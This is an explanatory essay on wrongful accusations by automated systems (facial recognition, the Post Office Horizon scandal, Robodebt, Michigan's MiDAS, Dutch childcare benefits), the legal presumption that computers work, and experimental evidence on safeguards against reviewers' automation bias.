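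Detroit previously relied more on internal approval. After the Williams case, its policy required three independent sign-offs, but the same resemblance can mislead every reviewer, as it can under the AI Act's two-person check. In 2023 a woman said police had wrongly charged her with carjacking when she was eight months pregnant. The chief then announced that officers would need other evidence that a suspect had the means, ability and opportunity to commit the crime.

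To apply a rule requiring independent evidence, Eurasia Review suggests ignoring the name the computer returned and asking what reliable evidence still connects that person to the crime. In the Lipps case, the publicly known evidence would have been her appearance. Police can gather the independent evidence after the search, as long as it doesn't rest on the resemblance. Phone records that placed Lipps in Fargo on the day of a withdrawal would have counted, even though nobody would have requested them without the match.

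Independent evidence can still be too weak to identify the culprit. In the earlier example, each of about 17 candidates had a 6% chance of being the culprit. Suppose the culprit drove a white car, and a detective finds that one candidate does too. If a fifth of innocent people drive white cars, about three other candidates probably do as well, and the chance that this one is guilty rises only to about 23%. A detective who investigates one candidate and stops at the first coincidence may never learn how many others match too.

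The Detroit rule will also prevent some justified arrests. If a stranger robs someone on an empty street and a camera records his face, the police may have only a match and the victim's identification. They would have to keep looking or drop the case. But with the figures in the line-up example, about three in five people arrested on that evidence would be innocent.

Whether officers follow the rule depends on who can detect violations. The ACLU of Michigan says that the federal court can enforce Detroit's agreement for four years, until 2028, and that the city must audit every case since 2017 in which police used facial recognition to obtain a warrant. If the audit finds an arrest without independent evidence, the police must tell a prosecutor. Jacksonville's sheriff has said that a match is not enough, but the city had no comparable agreement when Richardson was arrested.

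Detroit's rules don't apply to police elsewhere or to federal agencies. At the start of 2025, 15 states had laws on police use of facial recognition, but North Dakota did not. Immigration and Customs Enforcement, a federal agency, had agreed to at least $3.6 million in contracts with Clearview by June 2025, according to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026).

The settlement also requires police and prosecutors to tell defence lawyers when they have used facial recognition in a case. A lawyer who would otherwise see only an eyewitness who seems sure can then ask for the original image and the other candidates on the list, and explain to a court why the witness might have picked an innocent man.

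## Do tribunals and courts catch errors in computer-made accusations?

A defence lawyer who learns that a case began with a face match can at least ask for the original image. People whom a computer accuses of owing or stealing money have often had less evidence to examine, because the accuser's own system held the only record of the loss. Judges and tribunals eventually found errors in these accusations in four large episodes, in Britain, Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands, but the first ruling against the institution seldom stopped it.

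### The Post Office's missing money

Self-employed postmasters run most British post offices under contract. From 1999 they kept their accounts on Horizon, a computer system that Fujitsu supplied. Horizon calculated how much cash and stock a branch should hold. If the postmaster counted less, the system showed a shortfall, and the Post Office usually demanded that the postmaster pay the difference.

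The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), chaired by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, found that bugs in Horizon sometimes produced shortfalls when no money was missing. Some Fujitsu employees knew this before the system went live. Williams also concluded that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known it, yet the Post Office maintained that the data was always accurate.

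Between 2000 and autumn 2013, the Post Office itself prosecuted postmasters and branch staff in England and Wales, so the organisation that claimed to have lost the money also investigated the loss and decided whom to charge. In Scotland and Northern Ireland, public prosecutors brought the cases, but they also relied on Horizon data in most or all of them, and their independence offered little protection if they saw only the same figures.

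According to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system*, the inquiry put the number of people prosecuted at about 1,000. Williams thinks around 7.5% were acquitted. Many of the others pleaded guilty to false accounting, so no court examined their shortfalls. Some of them pleaded guilty because prosecutors offered to drop a theft charge.

Even when a court examined a computer-made accusation, it could get the answer wrong. In 2005 the Post Office sued Lee Castleton, a postmaster in Yorkshire, over a shortfall of about £26,000. He could not afford a lawyer for the trial. In January 2007 the High Court judge concluded that Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, had been working properly, and Castleton had to pay the alleged debt and £321,000 in costs.

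The High Court reached the opposite conclusion in December 2019, in a group action by about 555 claimants led by Alan Bates. Mr Justice Fraser ruled that bugs in Horizon could and did create false shortfalls. This time the claimants had lawyers, an expert and access to Fujitsu's records of known errors.

Fraser's ruling came six years too late to stop the Post Office's prosecutions. In July 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, had warned that its main expert witness, a Fujitsu engineer, had failed to tell courts about bugs he knew of. The Post Office stopped prosecuting soon afterwards but did not share the warning with the people already convicted. The ruling did help them appeal. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and after more than 100 successful appeals the government legislated in 2024 to overturn about 900 convictions together, as Flinders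 reports in *UK government risks ‘perpetuating’ Post Office injustice through response to Capture appeals*.

Thousands of other postmasters were never charged with a crime but paid for losses that had not happened. By the end of September 2026, compensation schemes had paid about £1.73 billion to more than 14,000 claimants, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

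### Averaged wages in Australia

Australia's welfare authorities ran a debt-recovery scheme popularly known as Robodebt from 2015 to 2019. The benefit a person could receive depended on their earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office held annual figures. When these didn't match what the person had reported, the scheme divided their annual pay evenly between fortnights and treated the result as their income for each fortnight.

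Suppose a woman earns $12,000 in the first half of the year and then loses her job. She receives a benefit for the other half and correctly reports that she is earning nothing. A year has 26 fortnights, so she earned about $923 in each of the 13 when she worked and nothing in the 13 when she was on benefit. Averaging produces a different history:

$12,000 ÷ 26 = $461.54 a fortnight

She now appears to have earned $461.54 in each fortnight she claimed for, or $6,000 in total. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above $100 a fortnight (a simplified rule), the system calculates that she was overpaid $180.77 each time. Over 13 fortnights that adds up to a debt of $2,350, although she owes nothing.

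Both records in this example are correct. An official who compared them again would find the same discrepancy, and would catch the mistake only by realising that an annual total can't show when someone earned the money. Before 2016, officials often asked employers for pay records. From 2016 the scheme largely dropped that step and told recipients to explain the discrepancy online. If someone didn't reply, or no longer had payslips from several years earlier, the system could raise the averaged debt without anyone checking it.

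The law required the department to have evidence of a debt before demanding repayment, but in practice the recipient had to prove that there was no debt. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that averaging could not establish a debt and that the recipient had no duty to disprove it. He reached the same conclusion in four later cases.

The scheme continued for more than two years. Carney sat at the tribunal's first level, which did not publish its decisions, and each decision settled only its own case. The department could have appealed to a higher level, which did publish its decisions, but it accepted each defeat. This kept the legal question out of public view, and the department went on sending the same demands to other people.

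A case in the Federal Court, where a government loss would be public, ended this. Deanna Amato, a local government employee, challenged her debt with the help of Victoria Legal Aid. In November 2019 the government announced that it would stop relying on averaging alone, and a few days later it conceded that her debt was unlawful. Justice Murphy, who approved a settlement for other recipients in 2021, found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission reported in 2023 that government lawyers had warned as early as 2014 that averaging did not fit the legislation.

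### Silence as proof of fraud in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. It compared claimants' reports with employers' records and, like Robodebt, sometimes spread a person's earnings over weeks when they had not worked. MiDAS went beyond alleging overpayments and also issued findings of fraud.

Fraud requires intent, so the system sent the claimant a questionnaire asking whether she had intentionally given false information and why she had believed she was entitled to benefits. She had ten days to answer. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped using once they found work. If no answer arrived, the system recorded a finding of fraud, and the agency could demand the money back plus a penalty of up to four times the amount. The agency collected by taking wages and tax refunds.

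The agency should have had to prove that the claimant lied, but it treated her failure to respond as proof. Some claimants appealed and won before administrative law judges, who hear disputes with state agencies. Each win cancelled one person's debt but did not require the agency to review anyone else's. People who learned of the accusation only when money was missing from their wages had often missed the 30-day deadline for appealing.

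In April 2015, several claimants and a trade union sued in federal court. The agency stopped issuing fully automated fraud findings that August, before the court ruled on any of their claims. In a 2017 settlement, it agreed to review past cases. Michigan's Supreme Court decided in 2022 that people could seek damages from the state for violations of their right to due process.

The agency's review covered findings from October 2013 to August 2015. The computer made 40,195 of them alone, and 85% were wrong. Staff had some involvement in another 22,589, but 44% of those, about 9,900, were still false accusations.

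These figures come closer to measuring the effect of human review than anything from the other three episodes, but they don't isolate it. Cases that reached an employee may already have differed from the others, for example because the claimant had answered the questionnaire. We also don't know how many of the 9,900 people the same employees would have accused if MiDAS had not flagged them.

### The Dutch courts' strict reading

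The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefit to parents in advance and settles the amount later. From 2013 it used a model that scored applications for the risk of error or fraud, and officials examined those with high scores. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that one of the model's risk indicators, whether applicants were Dutch nationals, was unlawful. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials received no explanation of why an application had scored highly.

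The model was only one of the ways parents were drawn into the scandal. Investigators also stopped payments to all the clients of a childminding agency they suspected of fraud, without first establishing that a particular family had done anything wrong. In either case, parents had to prove they had paid their full share of the childcare costs and had the correct paperwork. If a parent had received €10,000 but could not document the last €200 of her own contribution, the authority could reclaim all €10,000.

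Parents challenged this all-or-nothing rule in court. A few district judges tried to apply it less strictly, but the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, held for years that the law did not allow a smaller repayment. It reversed its position in October 2019, after journalists and members of parliament had exposed what was happening to the families. A parliamentary inquiry in December 2020 blamed the administrative courts as well as the tax authority, ministers and parliament, and the government resigned the next month. The Dutch authorities have since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

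The inquiry also found that the tax authority had given parents and judges incomplete files. In 2017 one of its lawyers, Sandra Palmen, advised that the authority had treated the childminding agency's clients wrongly and should compensate them. Her managers did not follow the advice, and it became public only in 2020.

### Bias, presumption or concealment

The four episodes that people often describe as deference to computers may have different explanations. A reviewer may have trusted the output too much, the law may have required a court to presume that the computer worked, or the institution may have hidden contrary evidence and disregarded rulings against it. The record supports some of these explanations more strongly than others.

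| Episode | Reviewers' automation bias | Legal presumption that the computer worked | Evidence withheld, or warnings and rulings disregarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Plausible, but nobody measured it | Yes | Yes, over many years |
| Robodebt | Little, since usually nobody reviewed the debt | Irrelevant, since the computer did the sums correctly | Yes, both legal advice and tribunal rulings |
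| MiDAS | Possible where staff took part | No, though the agency treated silence as proof | Less clear |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Possible where officials checked high-risk cases | No | Yes, incomplete files and a lawyer's advice |

Even a sceptical juror with no automation bias might well have wrongly convicted a defendant in a Horizon trial, because of what the Post Office left out. The juror would have heard that money was missing, that only the defendant and her staff had handled it, and that the supplier's expert knew of no relevant fault. A guilty verdict would have been reasonable on that evidence.

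It is harder to tell whether Post Office investigators showed automation bias. Some may have believed in Horizon so firmly that they stopped looking for other explanations, which would be a clear example of it. Others may have known it could be wrong, or had reasons to recover money whatever they believed. The inquiry has not yet published its findings on individual investigations. In July 2026 Williams said in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* that the remaining five volumes were still some months from completion.

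Automation bias explains least in Australia, where the department had removed the official who might have deferred to the computer. The lawyers and the tribunal member who did examine income averaging recognized that it was flawed, so training them to distrust computers would not have helped. The department needed a duty either to appeal adverse rulings or to publish them and apply them to everyone in the same position.

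Automation bias also explains little about the Dutch courts. The Council of State enforced a harsh reading of a statute, and would have reached the same result if a person had selected the families by hand. The officials who received unexplained risk scores could have been influenced by the scores, or by prejudice that the scores seemed to confirm.

In Michigan the main fault was the procedure, since a rule that treats an unanswered message as fraud will produce false findings even if the underlying data is perfect. Deference could explain the 44% error rate more readily than it could explain the rest of the record, but the rate could also be explained by staff seeing only what the computer had put in the file.

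### Why English courts presume that computers work

A legal presumption in favour of the computer mattered in only one of the four episodes, the Horizon cases. Australia's Evidence Act 1995 contains a similar presumption, but it did not affect Robodebt, because the computer divided the wages correctly and the mistake was relying on an average. England and Wales previously had the opposite rule. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 barred a computer-produced statement from evidence unless the party using it could show both that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking improper use had made it inaccurate, and that the computer had been operating properly or any malfunction had not affected the statement.

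In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended repealing section 69 without replacing it. The repeal took effect in 2000, the year the Horizon prosecutions began. Since then courts have applied a rebuttable common-law presumption that a computer was working correctly at the relevant time. If the defence shows that the software may have malfunctioned, the prosecution must prove that it worked, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains.

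Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law*, an opinion article, calls the repeal "fatal" for the postmasters and says the Post Office itself had argued for it in its response to the Law Commission. The article also cites the barrister Paul Marshall, who thinks the commission wrongly assumed that most computer errors are either obvious to the user or the user's fault. A Horizon bug that altered a balance overnight was not obvious to the postmaster and was not the postmaster's fault.

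The presumption that the computer worked harms defendants mainly by limiting disclosure, the prosecution's duty to hand over material that might help the defence. A defendant who wants more than the prosecution offers has to give a reason for thinking that such material exists. Under the presumption, a request for every error log can look speculative. The postmaster therefore needs evidence of a bug to get the logs in which to look for that evidence.

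Seema Misra, a postmaster in Surrey, repeatedly asked for Horizon data before her trial in 2010. The court let the trial go ahead without much of it, the jury convicted her of theft, and she went to prison while pregnant. Her conviction was among the 39 that the Court of Appeal quashed in 2021.

A presumption based on a system's general reliability is also a weak guide to whether a particular accusation is true. Suppose that in one year 25 of 10,000 postmasters steal, and that bugs create a false shortfall in another 50 branches. The accounts are free of bugs in 99.5% of branches, but investigators look only at the 75 branches with shortfalls, and the computer is wrong in two-thirds of those.

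### Would the old rule have helped?

The government puts more weight on the Post Office's conduct. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* attributes the wrongful convictions to deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and points out that no change to the presumption that computers work correctly can stop a party from misleading a court. It accepts that reform might still help defendants question computer evidence and put more pressure on whoever supplies it.

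Some evidence comes from Capture, accounting software that some Post Office branches used before Horizon. Narinder Aujla, who ran a branch in Dudley, began to see discrepancies about a year after he installed it, and at first made up the small ones with his own money. A court convicted him of theft in March 1998 over a £10,000 loss, and he received a four-month prison sentence. The Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, referred his case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026 (*Third Post Office ‘Capture’ conviction referred by CCRC*).

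Section 69 was still in force at his trial and in 1998, when another postmaster, Patricia Owen, was convicted. A computing consultancy had told her solicitors in 1997 that Capture had faults a user might not notice. If Capture did cause these losses, the duty to show that the computer was working properly did not protect either postmaster. Such a duty is easy to meet if the court accepts a general assurance from someone who has never looked for bugs. The Post Office was contesting the Capture appeals that had reached the court by May 2026 (Flinders, *Post Office to contest Capture conviction appeal despite chairman support*), so the faults in those cases remained in dispute.

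Marshall and a group of lawyers and computer scientists proposed a more specific rule than section 69 in a 2020 paper for the Ministry of Justice. The party relying on the computer would first have to disclose its records of known bugs, system changes and security audits. If it could not produce them, or if they gave reason for doubt, it would have to prove that the problems had not affected the evidence. Fujitsu kept a log of known errors in Horizon, so this rule would have given a postmaster's lawyer a specific document to request. The rule would still have depended on the Post Office admitting that the log existed.

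### Breathalysers and ledgers

Few people want prosecutors to have to prove in each case that the device works. Many driving prosecutions involve computer evidence, and the ministry warns that proving every machine reliable could slow cases down. If 1,000 drivers each used a right to an hour of expert evidence on the same model of breathalyser, the courts would spend 1,000 hours on a question that one thorough test could largely settle.

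The better argument for presuming that a computer works correctly is that some devices can be checked against a known standard. The breathalysers in British police stations test themselves on a gas of known alcohol content before and after the suspect blows. Nobody could check a Horizon balance this way, because the true balance was in dispute.

Even so, defendants need some way to rebut the presumption that routine devices are accurate. In 2018 New Jersey's Supreme Court threw out breath-test results that affected more than 20,000 people, because a police sergeant had skipped a step when calibrating the machines. Those drivers could not have discovered the skipped step from their own readings. A sensible rule might presume that a device is accurate only if the police can produce its calibration record.

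The Ministry of Justice's reforms would cover evidence that software generates, such as Horizon accounts and automated fraud detection, but not material that a device merely captures or records. The ministry puts breathalyser readings, photographs, text messages and reports on the contents of mobile phones in the second group. The phone reports do not fit well there, because software has to interpret the phone's data to produce them and can get a time or a sender wrong.

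The *Probable Futures submission in response to call for evidence*, from a research project on AI in policing and justice, argues that both English rules are out of date, citing systems that give probabilities, such as face matching and risk prediction. A face-matching program can work as designed and still name the wrong person, so asking whether the computer was "operating properly" won't catch the most likely source of error.

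The ministry took evidence on these issues between January and April 2025. By September 2026 it had not published the promised summary of responses, and the presumption was still law.

### A proposed American rule

In American federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the side that calls an expert to show the judge that the testimony rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, describes how a party could avoid this requirement by offering the output of an AI system through a witness who merely "pressed the button", such as an employee who ran a face search but does not know how the software works. The other side would then have no expert to cross-examine, and Rule 702 might not apply.

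The committee, which Judge Jesse Furman chairs, drafted Rule 707 to close that gap. If a machine's output would count as expert opinion had a person given it, the side offering it would have to meet the same reliability standards as for expert testimony. The draft was open for public comment from August 2025 to February 2026, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

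Some commenters thought the rule addressed a problem that did not yet exist. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association called the rule redundant. Most commenters agreed that the term "machine-generated" was too broad.

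People also disagreed about whether a court should ever admit such evidence without an expert to explain it. Requiring one every time would protect defendants but exclude a system that independent tests had shown to be sound. In May 2026 the committee revised the text in response. The new version:

- covers "artificial intelligence", which it defines as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions;
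- ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output, but lets a judge accept other proof in exceptional circumstances;
- requires reasonable notice, so that the other side has a fair chance to respond.

The notice requirement could matter most to a defendant with little money. A lawyer who learns of a face match a month before trial can look for an alibi or an expert, but it is too late to do so if the lawyer first hears of the match from a witness at trial.

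The committee did not ask to advance the revised rule, and in June the body above it sent it back for more study. LexVisio reports plans for a small conference on the draft in autumn 2026. Bloomberg Law calculated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years (*Proposed FRE 707 Stalls*, 2026).

Federal courts currently have Rule 702 for experts and Rule 901(b)(9), which lets a party authenticate a system's output by showing that the system produces accurate results. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses a suggestion to abolish Rule 901(b)(9) because it confuses whether evidence is genuine with whether it is reliable. The committee's adviser warned that abolishing it could cause trouble for simple machine evidence. The British ministry has a similar worry about breathalysers.

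Even if it had been in force, Rule 707 would have done little in cases like the four above. A Horizon balance is arguably an ordinary business record, not a prediction or a recommendation. The federal rules don't govern state unemployment hearings, so Rule 707 would not have applied to the MiDAS cases. A rule about what a jury may hear also doesn't protect someone who pleads guilty, or who pays a false debt because she has lost the payslips she needs to disprove it.

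## Which safeguards reduce deference when tested?

When someone pays a false debt without protest, no tribunal reviews it, so the official who reviews the flag may be the only person who could stop it. Researchers have tested several ways to make reviewers check more carefully, but nearly always on students or online volunteers.

### Training people about the bias

Citron's first proposed rule for hearings is to teach officers that computers make mistakes and that people tend to follow them anyway. As evidence that such training works, Citron cites an experiment that appears to be Skitka's *Automation bias and errors* (2000). In that study, 144 students flew the simulated aircraft described earlier, alone or in pairs, again with six unannounced events and six wrong instructions.

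Skitka told one group of students that they could check the aid's instructions against the map and gauges, and told a second group that they must. A third group was also told to check, and received a lesson on automation bias that explained errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them.

| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| "You can check" | 3.84 |
| "You must check" | 3.31 |
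| "You must check", plus the lesson on automation bias | 2.59 |

Students who had the lesson made about a third fewer errors of commission than those who had only been told they could check. But the training had no significant effect on errors of omission. Across all groups, students missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events. The result supports only part of Citron's case. A trained official may be more likely to question a false debt, but no more likely to ask about a hardship exemption that the program did not flag.

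Skitka reports that the lesson also worked better than just ordering participants to check. That comparison is shaky, because each kind of training had only about 32 individuals or pairs. The two averages differed by 0.72 instructions, but a simple comparison of them has a margin of error of almost one instruction. The experiment was also small enough to miss a modest effect on omissions.

Students still followed 43% of the wrong instructions after the lesson on the bias, even though they flew in the same session. An official might review a flag months after taking the course.

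Skitka counted errors on the events that the aid got wrong, but not how often trained students ignored correct instructions. This omission matters a great deal when most flags are right. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 flags are wrong, and training cuts the share of these that officials accept from 64% to 43%, as in the experiment. About four fewer people then receive a false demand. If the same training makes officials reject another 1% of the 980 correct flags, the agency misses about ten real debts. It may still consider the training worthwhile, since a false demand can do more harm than an uncollected debt, but it needs to measure both effects to decide.

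General knowledge of AI is not a substitute for training about automation bias. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) describes a study of decision support in healthcare in which people with moderate knowledge of AI over-relied on it more often than either novices or experts. An introductory AI course could conceivably make a novice official more likely to over-rely on it.

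### Giving reasons and answering for results

Citron's second rule would require hearing officers to explain how far they relied on an automated output. She cites a paper by Cummings for the claim that people show less bias when they have to explain their reliance. She also draws on the long-standing view in administrative law that written reasons are valuable.

According to RAND, people showed less automation bias when researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. These experiments give more support to holding officers accountable in those ways than to requiring written reasons, which makes an officer accountable for how she decided rather than for whether she was right.

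In *Justifying the judgment process affects confidence but neither accuracy, nor strategy use*, Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017) tested the effect of making people justify how they reached a judgment. They expected this to help with some tasks and hinder others, especially those that depend on remembering earlier cases. It affected people's confidence but made them no more accurate. In a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand participants, people held accountable for the accuracy of their forecasts did better than people held accountable for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. Both studies suggest that an officer could write a respectable explanation without making a better decision, though neither tested people reviewing a computer's allegations.

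Holding people accountable helped in at least one experiment with an unreliable decision aid. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* gave 52 students a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid misidentified more targets, but this difference disappeared among students held accountable.

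Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed, and found that holding them accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable for their performance did make fewer errors, but that may only be because conscientious pilots both feel responsible and check their instruments. Pilots are also already responsible for the safety of everyone on board, so being accountable to a researcher may add little. It's hard to say whether a benefit official would respond more like the pilots or the students.

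Written reasons also take time. If each takes two minutes, an official who confirms 200 flags in an eight-hour day would spend 400 minutes writing, and she would probably copy the same paragraph into every file. Reasons can still help the claimant see what to contest, so an agency might require them even if they don't reduce deference.

To hold officials accountable for results, an agency must check whether they were right both when they accepted a flag and when they rejected one. If a supervisor hears only about false demands, an official can protect herself by rejecting every doubtful flag, including those that are correct.

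### A second reviewer

Adding a second person did not significantly reduce errors in Skitka's experiment. One student in each pair flew the aircraft and pressed the buttons, while the other helped monitor the screen and worked through up to 75 multiplication problems. The pairs missed about as many unannounced events and followed about as many wrong instructions as students working alone.

With 48 pairs and 48 solo students, the margin of error was about three-quarters of an instruction, so a small benefit could have gone undetected. Skitka mentions a parallel study in which pairs of professional pilots also showed automation bias, but that study had no solo pilots for comparison.

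The design resembles a common office arrangement, in which a busy supervisor approves a colleague's decision after seeing the same screen. It doesn't test a second reviewer who works separately, without knowing the computer's answer or the colleague's. People in pairs can leave the checking to each other, as well as to the computer. A separate reviewer can't do that so easily, but a full second review takes about as much staff time as the first.

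### Explanations and confidence figures

An official can check an explanation such as "Employer reported $1,200 for January; claimant reported $400" against a payslip in seconds. If the explanation is that the file "matches patterns associated with undeclared income", the official has no quick way to check it but may still find it reassuring.

Experiments have found that explanations can either increase or reduce over-reliance on automated outputs. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper about AI systems that use other software tools, reviews the research on people and reports that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. This favours explanations that point to a particular document, at least for debts and identifications. Risk scores are harder to check, because even a true account of how the program calculated a score doesn't show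 whether the defendant will reoffend.

Results also depend on how an experiment measures automation bias. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested explanations about the fairness of AI recommendations on parole. It measured automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI, so an explanation that led them to accept more good recommendations would count as increasing the bias.

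A confidence figure can help an official decide which flags to check first. Suppose a program labels 900 flags "99% certain" and 100 flags "70% certain", and both labels are accurate. She would expect nine wrong flags among the 900 and 30 among the 100, so an hour spent on the less certain group should find far more errors. But the errors affecting the nine claimants in the larger group are less likely to be found, because she has a good reason not to check their files.

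Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked people to predict strangers' incomes with the help of a program. Confidence figures helped participants judge when to trust the program but were not enough to make their decisions more accurate, because participants also needed information the program lacked. An official who has no payslip and no phone number for the employer likewise lacks the information needed to correct errors in an automated output.

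Some figures, such as the similarity score of a face match, look like measures of confidence but are not. An agency should therefore check these figures against real outcomes before showing them to anyone.

### Deciding before seeing the output

Designers can also make it harder to accept an answer without thinking. *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Buçinca and colleagues, calls these measures "cognitive forcing functions". In the experiment, 199 online participants tried to lower the carbohydrates in meals by swapping an ingredient, with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to choose an ingredient before they saw the advice, while others had to wait for it or click to request it. The researchers compared these designs with ones that simply showed the advice with an explanation or a note about its uncertainty.

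The forcing designs reduced over-reliance significantly more than the simple explanations did. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, which could be a problem for an agency whose staff find ways around software they dislike. People who enjoy effortful thinking also benefited more than others. Such designs might therefore help officials who already check carefully more than those who never check.

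Making people decide before they see the automated advice doesn't remove the bias. In Kahn and colleagues' experiment, both West Point cadets and members of the public sometimes followed wrong AI advice after identifying the aircraft themselves. The experiment doesn't show how much deciding first helped, if at all, because no participants saw the advice first. Deciding first may also make people defend their own answer against good advice.

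An official in a benefit office usually receives a file because the program flagged it, so he may assume there is a debt even if the screen hides the amount. The agency could mix in unflagged files so that receiving a file no longer suggests a problem, but if half the files were unflagged, he would have to review twice as many. It would take less work to show him the wage records and ask him to calculate any overpayment before he sees the program's $3,000 figure. He would still suspect a debt, but he would have to find it in the records.

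### Keeping information from the examiner

Forensic laboratories have gone further by controlling what an examiner knows and when she learns it. In sequential examination, she studies the print from the crime scene and records its features before she sees the suspect's print. She must document any later change to her notes. In blind examination, she never learns certain facts, such as that the suspect has confessed or that a colleague has already declared a match.

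The arrest of Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer, shows why the order in which examiners view prints matters. After the Madrid train bombings of 2004, an FBI computer search listed him as a possible source of a fingerprint found on a bag of detonators. An examiner decided the print was his, and two colleagues and a court-appointed expert agreed. Spanish police then traced the print to an Algerian man. The Justice Department's inspector general later concluded that examiners had found features in the blurred print partly because they had already seen them in Mayfield's. The FBI now requires examiners to document the crime-scene print before they look at the suspect's.

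There is also direct evidence that the way a computer presents candidates affects working examiners. In *The Impact of Human–Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012) gave 23 fingerprint examiners 3,680 computer-generated lists as part of their normal casework and secretly changed where the true match appeared. Its position affected how often examiners missed it. False identifications were more likely near the top of the list, and examiners made them even when the true match was further down.

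This experiment's results suggest a remedy that it did not test. Software could shuffle the candidates and hide their scores, for face matches as well as fingerprints. A second examiner could then review the same image and candidates without knowing whom the first had picked. If the top candidate is usually the right one, shuffling would deprive the first examiner of a useful clue, so a laboratory would need to check whether it leads her to miss more true matches.

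Someone has to control what the reviewer sees, which is difficult in a small police force where the detective who requests the search also reviews the result. Hiding the score also doesn't replace independent evidence when an innocent person looks like the culprit.

### Smaller caseloads and easier corrections

Research has not settled whether officials check more when they have more time. *Stuck on Suggestions* reports conflicting findings on whether time pressure increases automation bias, and suggests that the answer may depend on the task. The evidence on inexperience and mental workload is also inconclusive.

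Even so, it is unreasonable to give an official two minutes for a phone call that takes five. A smaller caseload makes checking possible but doesn't guarantee it. It also requires more staff time. Reviewing 10,000 flags takes one official 50 working days at 200 flags a day, and 500 working days at 20 a day.

Making corrections easier may be a better use of an agency's money. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a mistaken suggestion if doing so took extra work. People who viewed AI favourably also corrected fewer mistakes.

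When an office requires a written justification only for rejecting an automated flag, officials must do extra work to correct an error. The office could instead show the payslip beside the flag and require the same brief justification for accepting or rejecting it. But if rejecting a flag becomes easier than accepting it, tired officials may start rejecting correct flags.

### How an agency can test its own reviewers

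Results from volunteers may exaggerate automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. All four that did not used experts on tasks suited to their work. When studies did find the bias in experts doing their real task, the evidence was much weaker. Many of the other participants were online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and may know nothing about the subject.

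That is encouraging for experienced officials, but an office that rewards them for closing files gives them much the same incentive the online workers had. Experience may not protect them either, since more experienced pilots tended to show more automation bias in the study by Mosier and colleagues. An agency therefore has to find out how its reviewers behave in their own working conditions.

The most direct way to measure deference is to insert test cases with known errors into ordinary work. Airport security software similarly adds images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags and records whether screeners notice. A benefit agency could insert closed files in which an employer had reported a bonus in the wrong month, then count how many false debts its reviewers confirm.

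Suppose a team catches all 60 inserted errors. Its true miss rate could still be about 5%. To see why, let *p* be the chance of missing any one error. If the cases are independent, the chance of catching all 60 is

(1 − *p*)⁶⁰

With a miss rate of 5%, a perfect score would happen about 4.6% of the time, which is unlikely but possible. The highest miss rate that is compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes a perfect score happen 5% of the time, or about 4.9%. A handy approximation, known as the rule of three, is to divide 3 by the number of test cases:

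3 ÷ 60 = 5%

If the program sends the team 200 wrong flags a year, the team could miss up to about ten of them. To lower the upper limit on its miss rate to 1%, the team would have to catch about 300 inserted errors without missing any. The team's result is also weak evidence about individual reviewers. If six reviewers each caught all ten of their test errors, any one of them could still have a miss rate as high as 26%.

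The calculation holds only if the inserted errors resemble real ones. Reviewers who catch 60 misplaced bonuses may still miss a false debt created by averaging wages, because both records being compared are correct. Reviewers may also recognise test files. A team that rejected every flag would catch all 60 errors, so the agency must also count how many correct flags the team rejects.

Comparing decisions made with and without the automated output shows how the output affects them. An agency could randomly hide it from some officials and have auditors determine the right answer in a sample of files from both groups. This takes a lot of auditing, and an official who doesn't see a useful flag may miss a real debt.

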